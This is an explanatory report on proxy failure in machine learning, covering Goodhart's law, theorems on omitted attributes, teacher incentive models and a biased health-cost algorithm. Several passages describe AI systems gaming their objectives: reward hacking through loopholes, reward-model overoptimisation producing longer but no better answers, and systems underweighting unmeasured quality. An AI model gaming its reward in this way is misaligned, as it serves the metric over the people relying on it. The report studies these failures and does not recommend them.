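# Why machine learning favours what can be measured

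## What does it mean to say that machine learning favours what can be measured?

In machine learning, programmers supply examples or a score, and the program adjusts itself until its results improve, rather than following rules they wrote out. Most of today's artificial intelligence uses this method, including the systems that rank videos, screen job applications and write text. The improvement has to be measured as a number, so researchers and outside critics have argued that machine learning favours goals that people can count, such as clicks, test scores or solved problems, over goals that are hard to count, such as understanding, trust or well-being.

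The claim that machine learning favours what can be measured covers several different arguments, and evidence that would settle one may be irrelevant to another. We can separate them more easily by first asking where a learning system gets the number it optimises.

### How a learning system gets its objective

Suppose a school wants educated pupils and keeps a record of their test scores. It buys a program that decides which exercises each pupil should do next. The program starts from data: for several thousand past pupils, the exercises they did and the score they got in the exam that followed. The exam score is the label, meaning the answer that the program has to learn to predict. For pupil $i$, the program takes the exercises $x_i$ and computes a prediction $f_\theta(x_i)$, where $\theta$ stands for the program's adjustable numbers, its parameters. A loss function then turns all the errors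 into one figure, for example the average squared gap between the prediction and the real score $y_i$:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f_\theta(x_i)\big)^2$$

Training lowers that figure. The computer works out which small change to the parameters would reduce $L$ fastest, makes the change and starts again, often many thousands of times:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

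Here $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss and $\eta$ is the size of the step.

Engineers can use a reward to train a program to teach pupils rather than only predict their scores. The program picks the exercises, the pupil sits a test, and the rise in the pupil's score is the reward. Training makes choices that earned a high reward more likely in future. Suppose plan A raises scores by eight points but bores pupils so much that they stop reading at home, while plan B raises scores by six points and leaves them keen to read. The rewards are 8 and 6, so training moves the program towards plan A. This happens without anyone deciding that reading at home is worthless, because the reward only measures test scores.

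The *objective* is the number that training raises or lowers, such as a loss or a reward. The *aim* is what the people who build or use the system want from it. A school's aim is broad. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) lists life satisfaction, fitness for the future job market, intellectual curiosity and informed citizens among the outcomes that people want from education, and adds that these are long-term, hard to measure and often in conflict. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that the objective uses in place of the aim, which for the school is the test score. In the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), people care about $L$ attributes of the world, but the objective refers to only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. An attribute that matters to the aim but is missing from the proxy, such as curiosity in the school, is what the paper calls an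 *unmentioned attribute*.

*Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how long a system searches for ways to improve its objective. A head teacher who glances at the scores once a year applies very little, while a program that tries a million sequences of exercises applies a great deal. A *proxy failure* occurs when raising the proxy leaves the aim less well served. Whether Plan A is one depends on how much two extra points are worth compared with a habit of reading.

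The training calculation contains nothing that identifies the proxy as a proxy. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) says that designers know the objective function only stands in for the true objective, but for the system the two are identical. Thomas and Uminsky observe in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020) that in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks, a measure is the target by definition.

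### Four claims under one name

*Selection* is the claim that people first automate the tasks that are cheap to score. A company can mark ten million arithmetic answers for almost nothing, so it can train a program on them. Marking ten million classroom discussions would take ten million judgements by experienced teachers, so that task is automated later. Selection can be true without anything going wrong, because the arithmetic program may serve its purpose well. The claim predicts a difference in pace, and Paul Christiano, who works on keeping AI systems in line with what people want, has based a forecast about society on that difference. Faster progress on tasks that a computer can check than on tasks that only a person can judge would be evidence for selection, provided that people find both kinds equally hard and that both have as much data and money behind them. Equal progress would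 count against it. But progress is hard to see on a task without a good score, so people making this comparison could miss a real advance.

According to the *substitution* claim, a countable stand-in replaces the aim. This always happens inside the training calculation, so the debatable version of the claim is about people. Manheim describes managers who forget that their measures are imperfect and come to treat them as the goals themselves, a habit known in management research as surrogation. The same happens in a school if its staff begin by wanting educated pupils and end up wanting high scores. Showing this requires a case in which the score visibly diverged from the aim and the people in charge followed the score. A head teacher who drops plan A after seeing scores rise and library loans fall is a small piece of evidence against the claim. In some tasks, such as playing chess, the stand-in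 cannot diverge from the aim, because a recorded win is what the player wants.

*Neglect* is a stronger claim, that optimisation trades away whatever the proxy omits. This happens when resources are scarce. An hour of test practice is an hour the class does not spend in the library, so a program that searches hard for higher scores will eventually cut library time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of an imaginary system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity take effort and money to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. In the simulation, the total value of all four attributes rises, levels off and then falls, because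 the system keeps moving limited attention and screen space away from the two attributes the objective omits.

That constructed example shows that neglect is possible. To show that it happens in practice, someone has to observe an attribute that the objective leaves out falling as optimisation pressure rises, which means measuring something the designers did not. Good evidence of neglect will therefore tend to concern attributes that are difficult but possible to measure. It will be scarce for attributes that nobody knows how to measure, which worry critics most.

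Evidence against neglect would come from unmeasured attributes that increase along with the proxy, as reading for pleasure might if the test rewarded a wide vocabulary. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) collects mathematical results in which strong optimisation of a proxy stays useful, becomes useless or does harm, depending on how often extreme values occur in the true goal and in the proxy's error. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the dangers seriously but also warns against assuming that every proxy becomes harmful or that more optimisation always makes things worse. One bad proxy therefore does not prove neglect in general. The paper adds that a correlation between proxy and aim in old records does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the aim, so a reassuring correlation in last year's exam results would not refute neglect.

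A proxy can also go wrong without omitting anything. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies a model in which the system's objective includes every attribute that people care about, and still finds conditions under which catastrophic proxies exist. A school that added a curiosity questionnaire to its objective would fix one omission but could still have a bad objective.

A different claim, *representation*, holds that some values cannot be put in mathematical form at all, so relying on mathematics is itself a bias. Failed attempts to measure a value are weak evidence for this claim, since a questionnaire that measures curiosity badly may just be badly written. A defender has to argue that any number would misdescribe the value. One such argument starts with a parent who finds neither of two schools better, but does not find them equally good either, because a small improvement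 to one would not make the parent prefer it. Philosophers and economists say that such a parent has *incomplete preferences*. An opponent can reply with a mathematical object that does fit the parent's judgements. It need not be a single number (a *scalar*); it could be a list of numbers or a ranking with gaps in it. Most of the dispute is over whether such objects capture everything that matters and whether a learning system could use them.

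One of these claims can be true while another is false. Even if every value had an exact number, the school would still train its program on test scores, because they are easier to obtain than the exact number for curiosity, and neglect would be as much of a danger as before. Someone who believes that friendship has no number need not expect a program that teaches arithmetic to do any damage.

### Older versions of the worry

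Managers, economists and social scientists ran into these problems decades before engineers did. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 management article, collects cases in which an organisation rewards one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Universities hope for good teaching but reward publications, which are easier to document and count. One insurance company tried to measure how accurately its staff paid surgical claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers usually complained only when they were paid too little, so new employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

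Kerr suggests four causes for such arrangements, and only two concern measurement: a fascination with "objective" criteria, and too much weight on behaviour that is easy to see. The other two are putting morality or equity ahead of efficiency, and hypocrisy, where the people who set the rewards are getting what they want and merely claim to want something else. Hypocrisy matters for machine learning too. A video company may train its system on hours watched because satisfaction is hard to measure, or because it wants hours watched, in which case the measure isn't a stand-in for satisfaction.

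Also in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart drew a lesson from monetary policy. Central banks in several countries had adopted as targets monetary measures that had a stable relationship to inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, in which any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularity can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when the figures were collected. Most people now know the law in a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version drops Goodhart's "tend to" and so allows no exceptions.

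Campbell's law, which the American social scientist Donald Campbell formulated at around the same time, is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure on them to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, an experiment in Texarkana, contractors taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought that achievement tests might be good indicators when teachers taught normally, but not once the score became the goal of teaching. Manheim distinguishes Campbell's law, which concerns people who exploit a measure, from Goodhart's, which concerns inferences that stop working when the rules change.

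The McNamara fallacy is named after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense for much of the Vietnam War, whose department tracked the war through figures such as counts of enemy dead. O'Mahony (2017), writing about medicine, sums the fallacy up as "if it cannot be measured, it is not important". Daniel Yankelovich, who coined the term in 1971, described it in four steps. People measure what is easy to measure, disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary number, presume that the rest is unimportant, and finally say that it does not exist. Yankelovich thought the first step was fine as far as it went. That step resembles selection, and the later ones show how people can move from it to something much worse without ever deciding to.

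The old laws were about people, who can read the rules and look for a way round them. A program that lowers a loss function has no such intentions, so it was not obvious that the laws would apply to it. Manheim and Garrabrant helped extend them to programs by treating overoptimisation as a family of separate mechanisms, some of which involve no cheating. In Manheim's example, height and skill at basketball go together, but among the very tallest people the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest few. A coach who picks purely by height will miss them, although nobody has gamed anything. A program that picks the highest-scoring of a million candidates can miss the best ones in the same way. By then AI safety researchers had already named related problems. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recall "negative side effects", where designers leave out a feature that looked irrelevant but was important,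 and "reward hacking", where a program gets a high reward through a loophole.

### How this differs from other kinds of bias

In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimator's average estimate and the true value, $E[\hat{m}] - m$. An arithmetic test that scores every pupil three points too low is biased, and testing more pupils does not remove the bias. But a test can measure arithmetic exactly, with no bias, and still not record curiosity.

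In public debate, "bias" in AI more often means prejudice that a system picks up from its data. Christian (2020), in *The Alignment Problem*, describes résumé-sorting programs that inherited gender biases, and bail and parole algorithms that appear to assess Black and White defendants differently. In the school example, past teachers might have marked essays more harshly when the pupil came from a poor district, and a program trained on those marks would learn to do the same. Re-marking the essays fairly would fix that, but the program would still choose plan A.

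Real cases often mix substitution and prejudice. Thomas and Uminsky recount one in which researchers searched electronic medical records for the factors that best predict a stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the top predictors, which makes no medical sense. The records showed only who had gone to a doctor, had the right tests and received a billing code for stroke, so the model was largely picking out people who use a lot of health care. This is substitution, because the billing code stood in for the stroke itself. Insurance, time off work and racial and gender bias in diagnosis also affect who receives the code, so the same label reflected prejudice too. Removing the bias from diagnosis would make the records fairer, but they would still miss strokes in patients who never saw a doctor.

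## When does optimising a partial measure harm what it leaves out?

Of the claims in this report, neglect is the one mathematics can do most to settle. Small mathematical models make its conditions explicit, and in some of them researchers can prove when optimising a partial measure harms what it leaves out.

### A model of omission

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a state of the world by its $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, where more of any attribute is better. The function $U(s)$ represents the aim by measuring how valuable a state is to people. The proxy $\tilde{U}$ depends on only $J$ of the attributes.

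All the attributes draw on shared resources such as time, money or screen space. This limit is represented in the model by a constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lower bound $b_i$, just as pupils cannot read for less than zero hours a week.

The program starts from some state and changes the world gradually. It may take any route through the feasible states, provided that the proxy eventually reaches, or comes arbitrarily close to, its highest feasible value. This amounts to unlimited optimisation pressure. The model's other assumptions favour the designers. The program measures its $J$ attributes perfectly, luck plays no part and nobody cheats, so any harm comes only from leaving attributes out of the proxy.

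Their first theorem is that if the process settles, every attribute the measure leaves out ends at its lowest possible value.

1. Suppose that in the final state $s^*$ some unmentioned attribute $k$ is still above its floor.
2. Lower it by a small amount $\varepsilon$. This frees some resources, because $C$ rises with every attribute. The proxy stays the same, because it does not depend on $k$.
3. Spend the freed resources on an attribute $j$ that the proxy does include, raising it by a small amount $\delta$. Since $C$ has no sudden jumps, some $\delta$ above zero will fit.
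4. The proxy is now higher than it was at $s^*$. But $s^*$ had the highest feasible proxy value, so the supposition in step 1 was false.

In the school, then, library time would fall all the way to zero.

The proof assumes almost nothing about $U$. The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that it works even when the aim and the proxy share no attributes and were merely correlated at the start. It does depend on steps 2 and 3, where cutting one thing allows more of another. It also describes only the final state, so a head teacher couldn't use it to predict whether the library will empty in a month or in a century.

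### Two worked examples

An attribute can reach its floor without much harm, so we need to look at the amounts. Neth takes two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, with value $x + y$, floors at zero and the constraint

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

Each further unit takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best state splits the resources equally, so $2^x = 2^y = 10$, which gives $x = y \approx 3.32$ and a total of about 6.64. Suppose beauty, $y$, is hard to measure and the program maximises happiness, $x$, alone. Beauty ends at zero, which uses $2^0 = 1$ of the resources and leaves 19 for happiness. Then $x = \log_2 19 \approx 4.25$, and the total is also about 4.25.

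If the world starts at (3, 3), it uses 16 of the 20 units of resource and has a total value of 6. Suppose the program uses up the spare resources before it cuts beauty.

| Point on the way | Happiness $x$ | Beauty $y$ | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources run out | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Total is back where it began | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Proxy reaches its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

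The program gives up two units of beauty to gain the last quarter of a unit of happiness, because its objective includes happiness but not beauty.

If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, the total ends slightly higher, at 4.25 rather than 4. It first rises to 6 at (4, 2), then loses most of that gain. Neth therefore separates two kinds of loss. Ideal proxy loss compares the end with the best feasible state, and here it is about 2.4 from either start. Actual proxy loss compares the end with the starting point, and it is 1.75 from (3, 3) but minus 0.25 from (2, 2). People do better with the crude proxy if finding and maximising the true total would use up more value than the ideal loss, which is about 2.4 units here.

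The same arithmetic works for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender. Value is the sum of its four attributes, none of which can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 units of each, for a total of 20. Optimising a proxy that adds up revenue and engagement quality raises each of them to $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$ and lowers both diversity and well-being to zero, so the total is 14.1. If the feed began with 2 units each of revenue and engagement quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being, its total would start at 16, climb to about 19.5 by the time the squares added up to 100, and then fall to 14.1.

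More generally, optimising a proxy that gives equal weight to $J$ of the four attributes produces a total of $10\sqrt{J}$, which is 10 with one attribute, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. In this example, each added attribute raises the total, but by less than the one before.

### How bad can it get?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. It uses the idea of a compact set, which is roughly a set that includes its own boundary and that nobody can travel through for ever in one direction without leaving. Consider all the states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least $u$:

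$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\}$$

Suppose that this set is compact for every $u$. Then for any incomplete proxy, any attribute it omits and any level $u$, there is a floor low enough that complete optimisation reduces value to $u$ or below. Conversely, if every incomplete proxy is dangerous in this way, the set must be compact for every $u$.

Neth's example satisfies the condition, and we can see the theorem's effect by lowering the floor for beauty from 0 to −10, with negative numbers standing for ugliness. The program now ends with about 4.32 units of happiness and −10 of beauty, for a total of −5.68. Lowering the floor has added 0.07 of a unit of happiness and ten units of ugliness.

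Worlds like this can arise from diminishing returns, which are common. The hundredth hour of test practice does less good than the first, and each hour taken from another activity does more harm as that activity becomes scarcer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the value it adds per unit of resource, $\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i} \big/ \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}$. If sensitivity shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, and some technical conditions hold, the sets are compact.

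The theorem describes what would happen if floors were low enough, and real floors may not be. It also requires the constraint to keep rising with every attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that their recommender meets the theorem's conditions, and the relevant sets are compact. But the constraint squares each attribute, so a value of −3 uses as many resources as 3, and pushing well-being below zero would free none. The total would stay at 14.1 however low the floor went.

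### Neth's alternative conditions

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition to explain proxy failure. It is too weak because it can hold even when optimising the proxy does no damage. For example, when the starting point is (2, 2), the floor at zero stops the decline soon enough to prevent damage.

The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every value function that has a worst possible level. Suppose we rescale the total in Neth's example to lie between 0 and 1 with the formula $1/(1 + e^{-(x+y)})$. Every state is then worth at least −1, including those in which beauty falls without limit, so the set of states worth at least −1 is not compact. But the new scale ranks the states in the same order as before, so the program still moves from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0) and people are still worse off, which is why a limit on how bad things can get should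 not make proxy failure impossible.

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds when every best feasible state keeps at least one unmentioned attribute above its floor. By the first theorem, complete optimisation of the proxy puts all unmentioned attributes at their floors, so it cannot end in a best state. *Actual Balance* holds when some unmentioned attribute is above its floor now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. In that case, complete optimisation must end in a state worse than the starting one. With beauty at zero, no feasible state is worth more than 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for a start worth 6 and fails for a start worth 4.

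These conditions also require less of the value function. Minimal Balance requires only that some states be best, while Actual Balance requires a ranking, which may be incomplete. So someone who doubts that education has an exact numerical value can still accept that maximising test scores would eventually harm it.

Actual Balance assumes much of what it is meant to prove. Once we know that the program ends with an attribute at its minimum, and that every such state is worse than today's, it follows that the program does harm. The condition's advantage is that it replaces a property of infinite sets with a question people can debate, such as whether a school would be worse than it is now if none of its pupils were curious, whatever their scores. Neth thinks the answer to such questions is often yes, because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. In Neth's example, a university department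 maximises its number of publications, but no number of papers makes up for their having no significance.

Optimising a proxy that omits something of value can still produce the best outcome. Suppose the constraint is $x + y \le 5$, value is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $y$. The program drives $x$ to zero and $y$ to 5, which is the best feasible state because each unit moved from $x$ to $y$ raises value by 1.

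A proxy that includes every attribute can still do harm if it trades them off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* bases its condition for disaster on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can be raised without lowering another. When the attributes are bounded, some proxy that rises with all of them will hold value at or below a level $\eta$ if and only if some state on the frontier has value $\eta$ or less. In one of the paper's examples, a restaurant program has an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it still gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

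We can test this on happiness and beauty. The proxy $20x + y$ includes beauty, but optimising it leads to (4.25, 0), the same point as optimising $x$ alone. The proxy $3x + y$ also has the wrong weights, yet it leads to about (3.91, 2.32), with a total of 6.23, about 0.4 short of the best. A rough weight for beauty is therefore far better than none, unless it is very rough. The theorem proves that disastrous weightings exist, but the paper states that it does not show how likely training is to produce one.

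### When omission does no harm

All of these proofs rely on competition for resources. If reading builds vocabulary that raises test scores, cutting library time makes high scores harder to reach. Step 2 of the proof then fails, and a program that searches well will add library time. This may protect only some of the reading, because the first hour each week might raise scores more than an hour of practice would, while the tenth might not. A program would then keep the first hour and cut the tenth.

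High floors also help. If a rule kept beauty at 2 or above, the program that starts from (3, 3) would end at (4, 2), with the total still 6. With a floor of 2.5, the total would rise to about 6.34. A law that guarantees library hours works like this. So does anything else that stops the program from changing an attribute, although Neth thinks it unwise to count on such luck.

Optimisation may also stop early. From (3, 3), any stop before happiness reaches 4 leaves people better off than they were, so a weak optimiser can use a partial measure safely for a long time. To stop a strong optimiser or change its proxy at the right moment, someone has to notice that the total has started to fall. In this example, it falls because beauty is declining, and nobody measures beauty.

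### An employee with two tasks

Economists proved a related result about people almost thirty years earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employees receive a fixed wage even when their employers could measure part of their work. One of their examples is a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores.

Suppose a teacher spends $m$ hours a week on skills that the test measures and $h$ hours on skills it does not, such as creative thinking. The burden of this work on the teacher, $C(m + h)$, depends only on the total hours. The teacher enjoys working up to, say, 40 hours a week and will do that much without a bonus. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of $\alpha$ for each unit of measured results. It considers the unmeasured work essential, so the value of the teaching is zero if $h$ is zero. For example, let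 the value be $h \times m$.

With no bonus, the teacher works 40 hours and does not mind how they are divided, so is willing to divide them as the school wishes. A split of 20 and 20 yields a value of 400. With any bonus, however small, moving an hour from $h$ to $m$ raises the teacher's pay without changing the total hours. The teacher therefore keeps moving hours until $h$ is zero, which reduces the value of the teaching to zero. A penalty on measured results fails too, because the teacher then abandons the measured task. The best choice is flat pay, $\alpha = 0$. Economists usually explain flat pay by saying that bonuses expose employees to luck, but here it is best even if the teacher is indifferent to risk.

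The result is stark because the model lets hours move freely between the tasks and makes the unmeasured one indispensable. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive a gentler version. Suppose that the test measures its own subject without error, and that the teacher does some unmeasured work for its own sake. Let $B_m$ be the value to the school of one more hour of test practice and $B_h$ the value of one more hour of discussion. If each extra hour of practice displaces $d$ hours of discussion, the school gains $B_m$ and loses $d \times B_h$, so the best bonus is

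$$\alpha = B_m - d\,B_h.$$

The displacement $d$ is a ratio of the teacher's costs, $C_{mh}/C_{hh}$. It is how much an hour of practice adds to the burden of further discussion, divided by how much an hour of discussion adds. If practice is worth 3, discussion is worth 5 and $d$ is 0.4, the best bonus is 1. At $d = 0.6$ it is zero. If practice makes discussion easier, so that $d$ is −0.2, the best bonus rises to 4. So the right reward for a measured task depends on how that task affects the unmeasured one, even when the measurement is perfect. If the teacher dislikes risk, errors in the test bring the bonus closer to zero.

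Holmstrom and Milgrom find some support in the fast-food industry. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The theory explains this difference by predicting that a manager on a large bonus would neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure, whereas an owner has reason to protect it. Companies may have had other reasons for paying their managers this way, so the pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove it.

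Designers of learning systems cannot simply copy the flat wage. A flat wage works for the teacher because the teacher already wants to do some of everything. A program that receives the same reward whatever it does learns nothing from that reward, so its behaviour stays as it was.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts the economic model to programs that have some such habits. An AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality. The evaluation drives its behaviour to a degree $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, and the remaining $1 - \lambda$ comes from the designers' aim, which the system has partly absorbed. Unmeasured dimensions therefore count for only $1 - \lambda$ times their true weight, while the evaluation adds weight to measured ones. Wang and Huang prove that effort on the unmeasured dimensions never exceeds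 the ideal amount, and under standard conditions falls short of it.

The shortfall can be small. Suppose two dimensions matter equally but only one is measured, its evaluation weight equals its true weight, and $\lambda = 0.5$. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the system puts 80% of its effort into the measured dimension and 20% into the other. Total value is only about 5% below what an even split would give. The distortion that Wang and Huang's theorem shows to be inevitable is a gap between the system and a perfect one. A system with that gap may still be much better than no system.

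They also argue that the gap grows as AI systems gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in its own way. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If every tool and every pair adds one dimension of quality, and designers can run only two checks per tool, the checks cover 36% of the dimensions with ten tools and 4% with a hundred. This assumes each check covers a single dimension. One test of the finished product could cover many interactions at once, so coverage may fall more slowly in practice.

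### Omission, noise and gaming

A measure can also fail for reasons unrelated to what it leaves out. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures that people attribute to Goodhart's law into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

*Regressional* failure occurs because the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, so picking the highest scores also favours those raised by luck. If knowledge and luck vary equally and independently, each following a bell curve, a pupil who scores 20 points above average on a test is on average only 10 points above average in knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest type of failure to overcome, since anyone who knows how noisy the test is can discount high scores. Both are right, because discounting corrects the estimate of pupils' knowledge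 but doesn't reveal which pupils were lucky.

Noise differs from omission because a score raised by noise doesn't come at the expense of anything else. A pupil with 20 extra points can still be expected to know more than one with 10. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that whether selection on a noisy measure becomes useless or harmful depends on how common extreme errors are. Imagine an exam system that very rarely adds 10,000 points to a paper by mistake. The top scorers are then the pupils who received those points, and they know no more than average. If the mistake happens only to blank papers, the top scorers are the pupils who know least.

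Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) model such cases formally in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation between score and goal fades among the very highest scores, but the goal keeps rising. They call this benign. They also construct a case in which large errors are much more common than large values of the goal and tend to occur where the goal is small. In that case, the average goal falls towards zero as the selector demands higher scores. With one setting of the model, doubling the required score cuts the average goal to about a quarter.

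*Extremal* failure occurs when optimisation pushes the world outside the range where people observed the relationship between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. Leaving something out of the proxy can produce the same pattern. In the happiness and beauty example, the proxy and the total rise together, one for one, until the spare resources run out at $x = 3.58$. After that they move in opposite directions. An analyst with data only from before that point would find a perfect correlation and no sign that it would reverse.

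In *causal* failure, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen with a reward model, a model trained on human judgements to score another program's answers. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better. This can happen even when making an answer longer doesn't make it worse.

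*Adversarial* failure requires another agent with goals of its own. In a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that in 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave pupils the answers to questions on statewide tests to get a better performance rating. A broader test would not have prevented this, because if the state had added a section on creative thinking, the teacher could have passed on those answers too.

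## What has happened when a countable stand-in replaced the real aim?

Many deployed systems predict a number, and people act on the prediction. This is milder than pushing an objective as far as it will go, the case covered by the theorem on unmentioned attributes. But a poor proxy can still do a lot of damage, because a hospital or police force may treat the predicted number as the thing it wanted to know. One of the best-documented cases comes from American health care.

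### Health costs and health needs

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, these algorithms score roughly 200 million people a year. Outside researchers can rarely see how they work, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had the inputs, objective and scores of one widely used algorithm, as well as the medical records of the patients it scored at a large academic hospital.

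The algorithm was meant to find the people with the greatest need for care. It used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict their total medical spending in the following year. Cost was a reasonable proxy for need. One goal of the programmes was to save money, sicker people cost more on average, and insurance claims already recorded each patient's costs, whereas there is no single precise measure of health. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar algorithms.

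The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. If the score had measured need, Black and White patients with the same score would have been about equally ill. The hospital automatically put forward everyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

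The score predicted cost accurately for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients received less care for the same need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible barriers, such as transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because costs understated how ill Black patients were.

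To estimate who lost places, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors could have corrected some of this. The hospital asked them to consider everyone above the 55th percentile, and their decisions largely determined who joined the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

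The researchers then trained three new algorithms on the same data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each one placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

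A designer could defend any of these labels. Switching from the first to the last reduces the spending captured by about a quarter and nearly doubles the share of Black patients. The share stays well below 46.5%, partly because the earlier simulation compared patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to an algorithm predicting the next year's health.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients in its own national data. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original study covered one algorithm at one medical centre, but the national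 figures remove much of that concern for this algorithm.

The repair was possible because the hospital had other records of illness, but an ordinary test of the algorithm would not have led anyone to look at them. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional evaluation would have accepted cost as a reliable measure, because cost does reliably measure the use of health care.

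### Recorded strokes and actual strokes

Diagnoses have a similar weakness, because a patient has to see a doctor to get one. *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) describes a simple statistical model that predicted later strokes in emergency department patients from demographic details and the previous year's diagnoses. An earlier stroke was the strongest predictor, and a history of cardiovascular disease was another. Both make medical sense. The other top predictors, including benign breast lumps, do not, and mainly picked out people who often saw a doctor.

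Mullainathan and Obermeyer built the model to illustrate a problem, and no hospital was using it to treat patients. They argued that health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, so a model trained on them can reproduce and even magnify doctors' mistakes.

Suppose 200 people in each of two groups of 10,000 have a stroke. Doctors record 180 of the strokes in the first group, whose members see doctors often, and 100 in the second. A model trained on those records will estimate the risk at 1.8% for the first group and 1% for the second, although the true risk is 2% for both. Both wrong estimates will look correct when the model is tested on similar records. If a hospital then used the model to decide whom to scan, it would scan more people in the first group and find still more of their strokes.

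*Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024) found in Florida data that strokes were roughly twice as likely to go undetected in Black patients as in others, mostly because doctors tested Black patients less often. The researchers could count the missed strokes because a stroke can be identified later, even if the first diagnosis was wrong. If a condition cannot be identified later, the same gap could exist without anyone being able to measure it.

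### A medical label that held up

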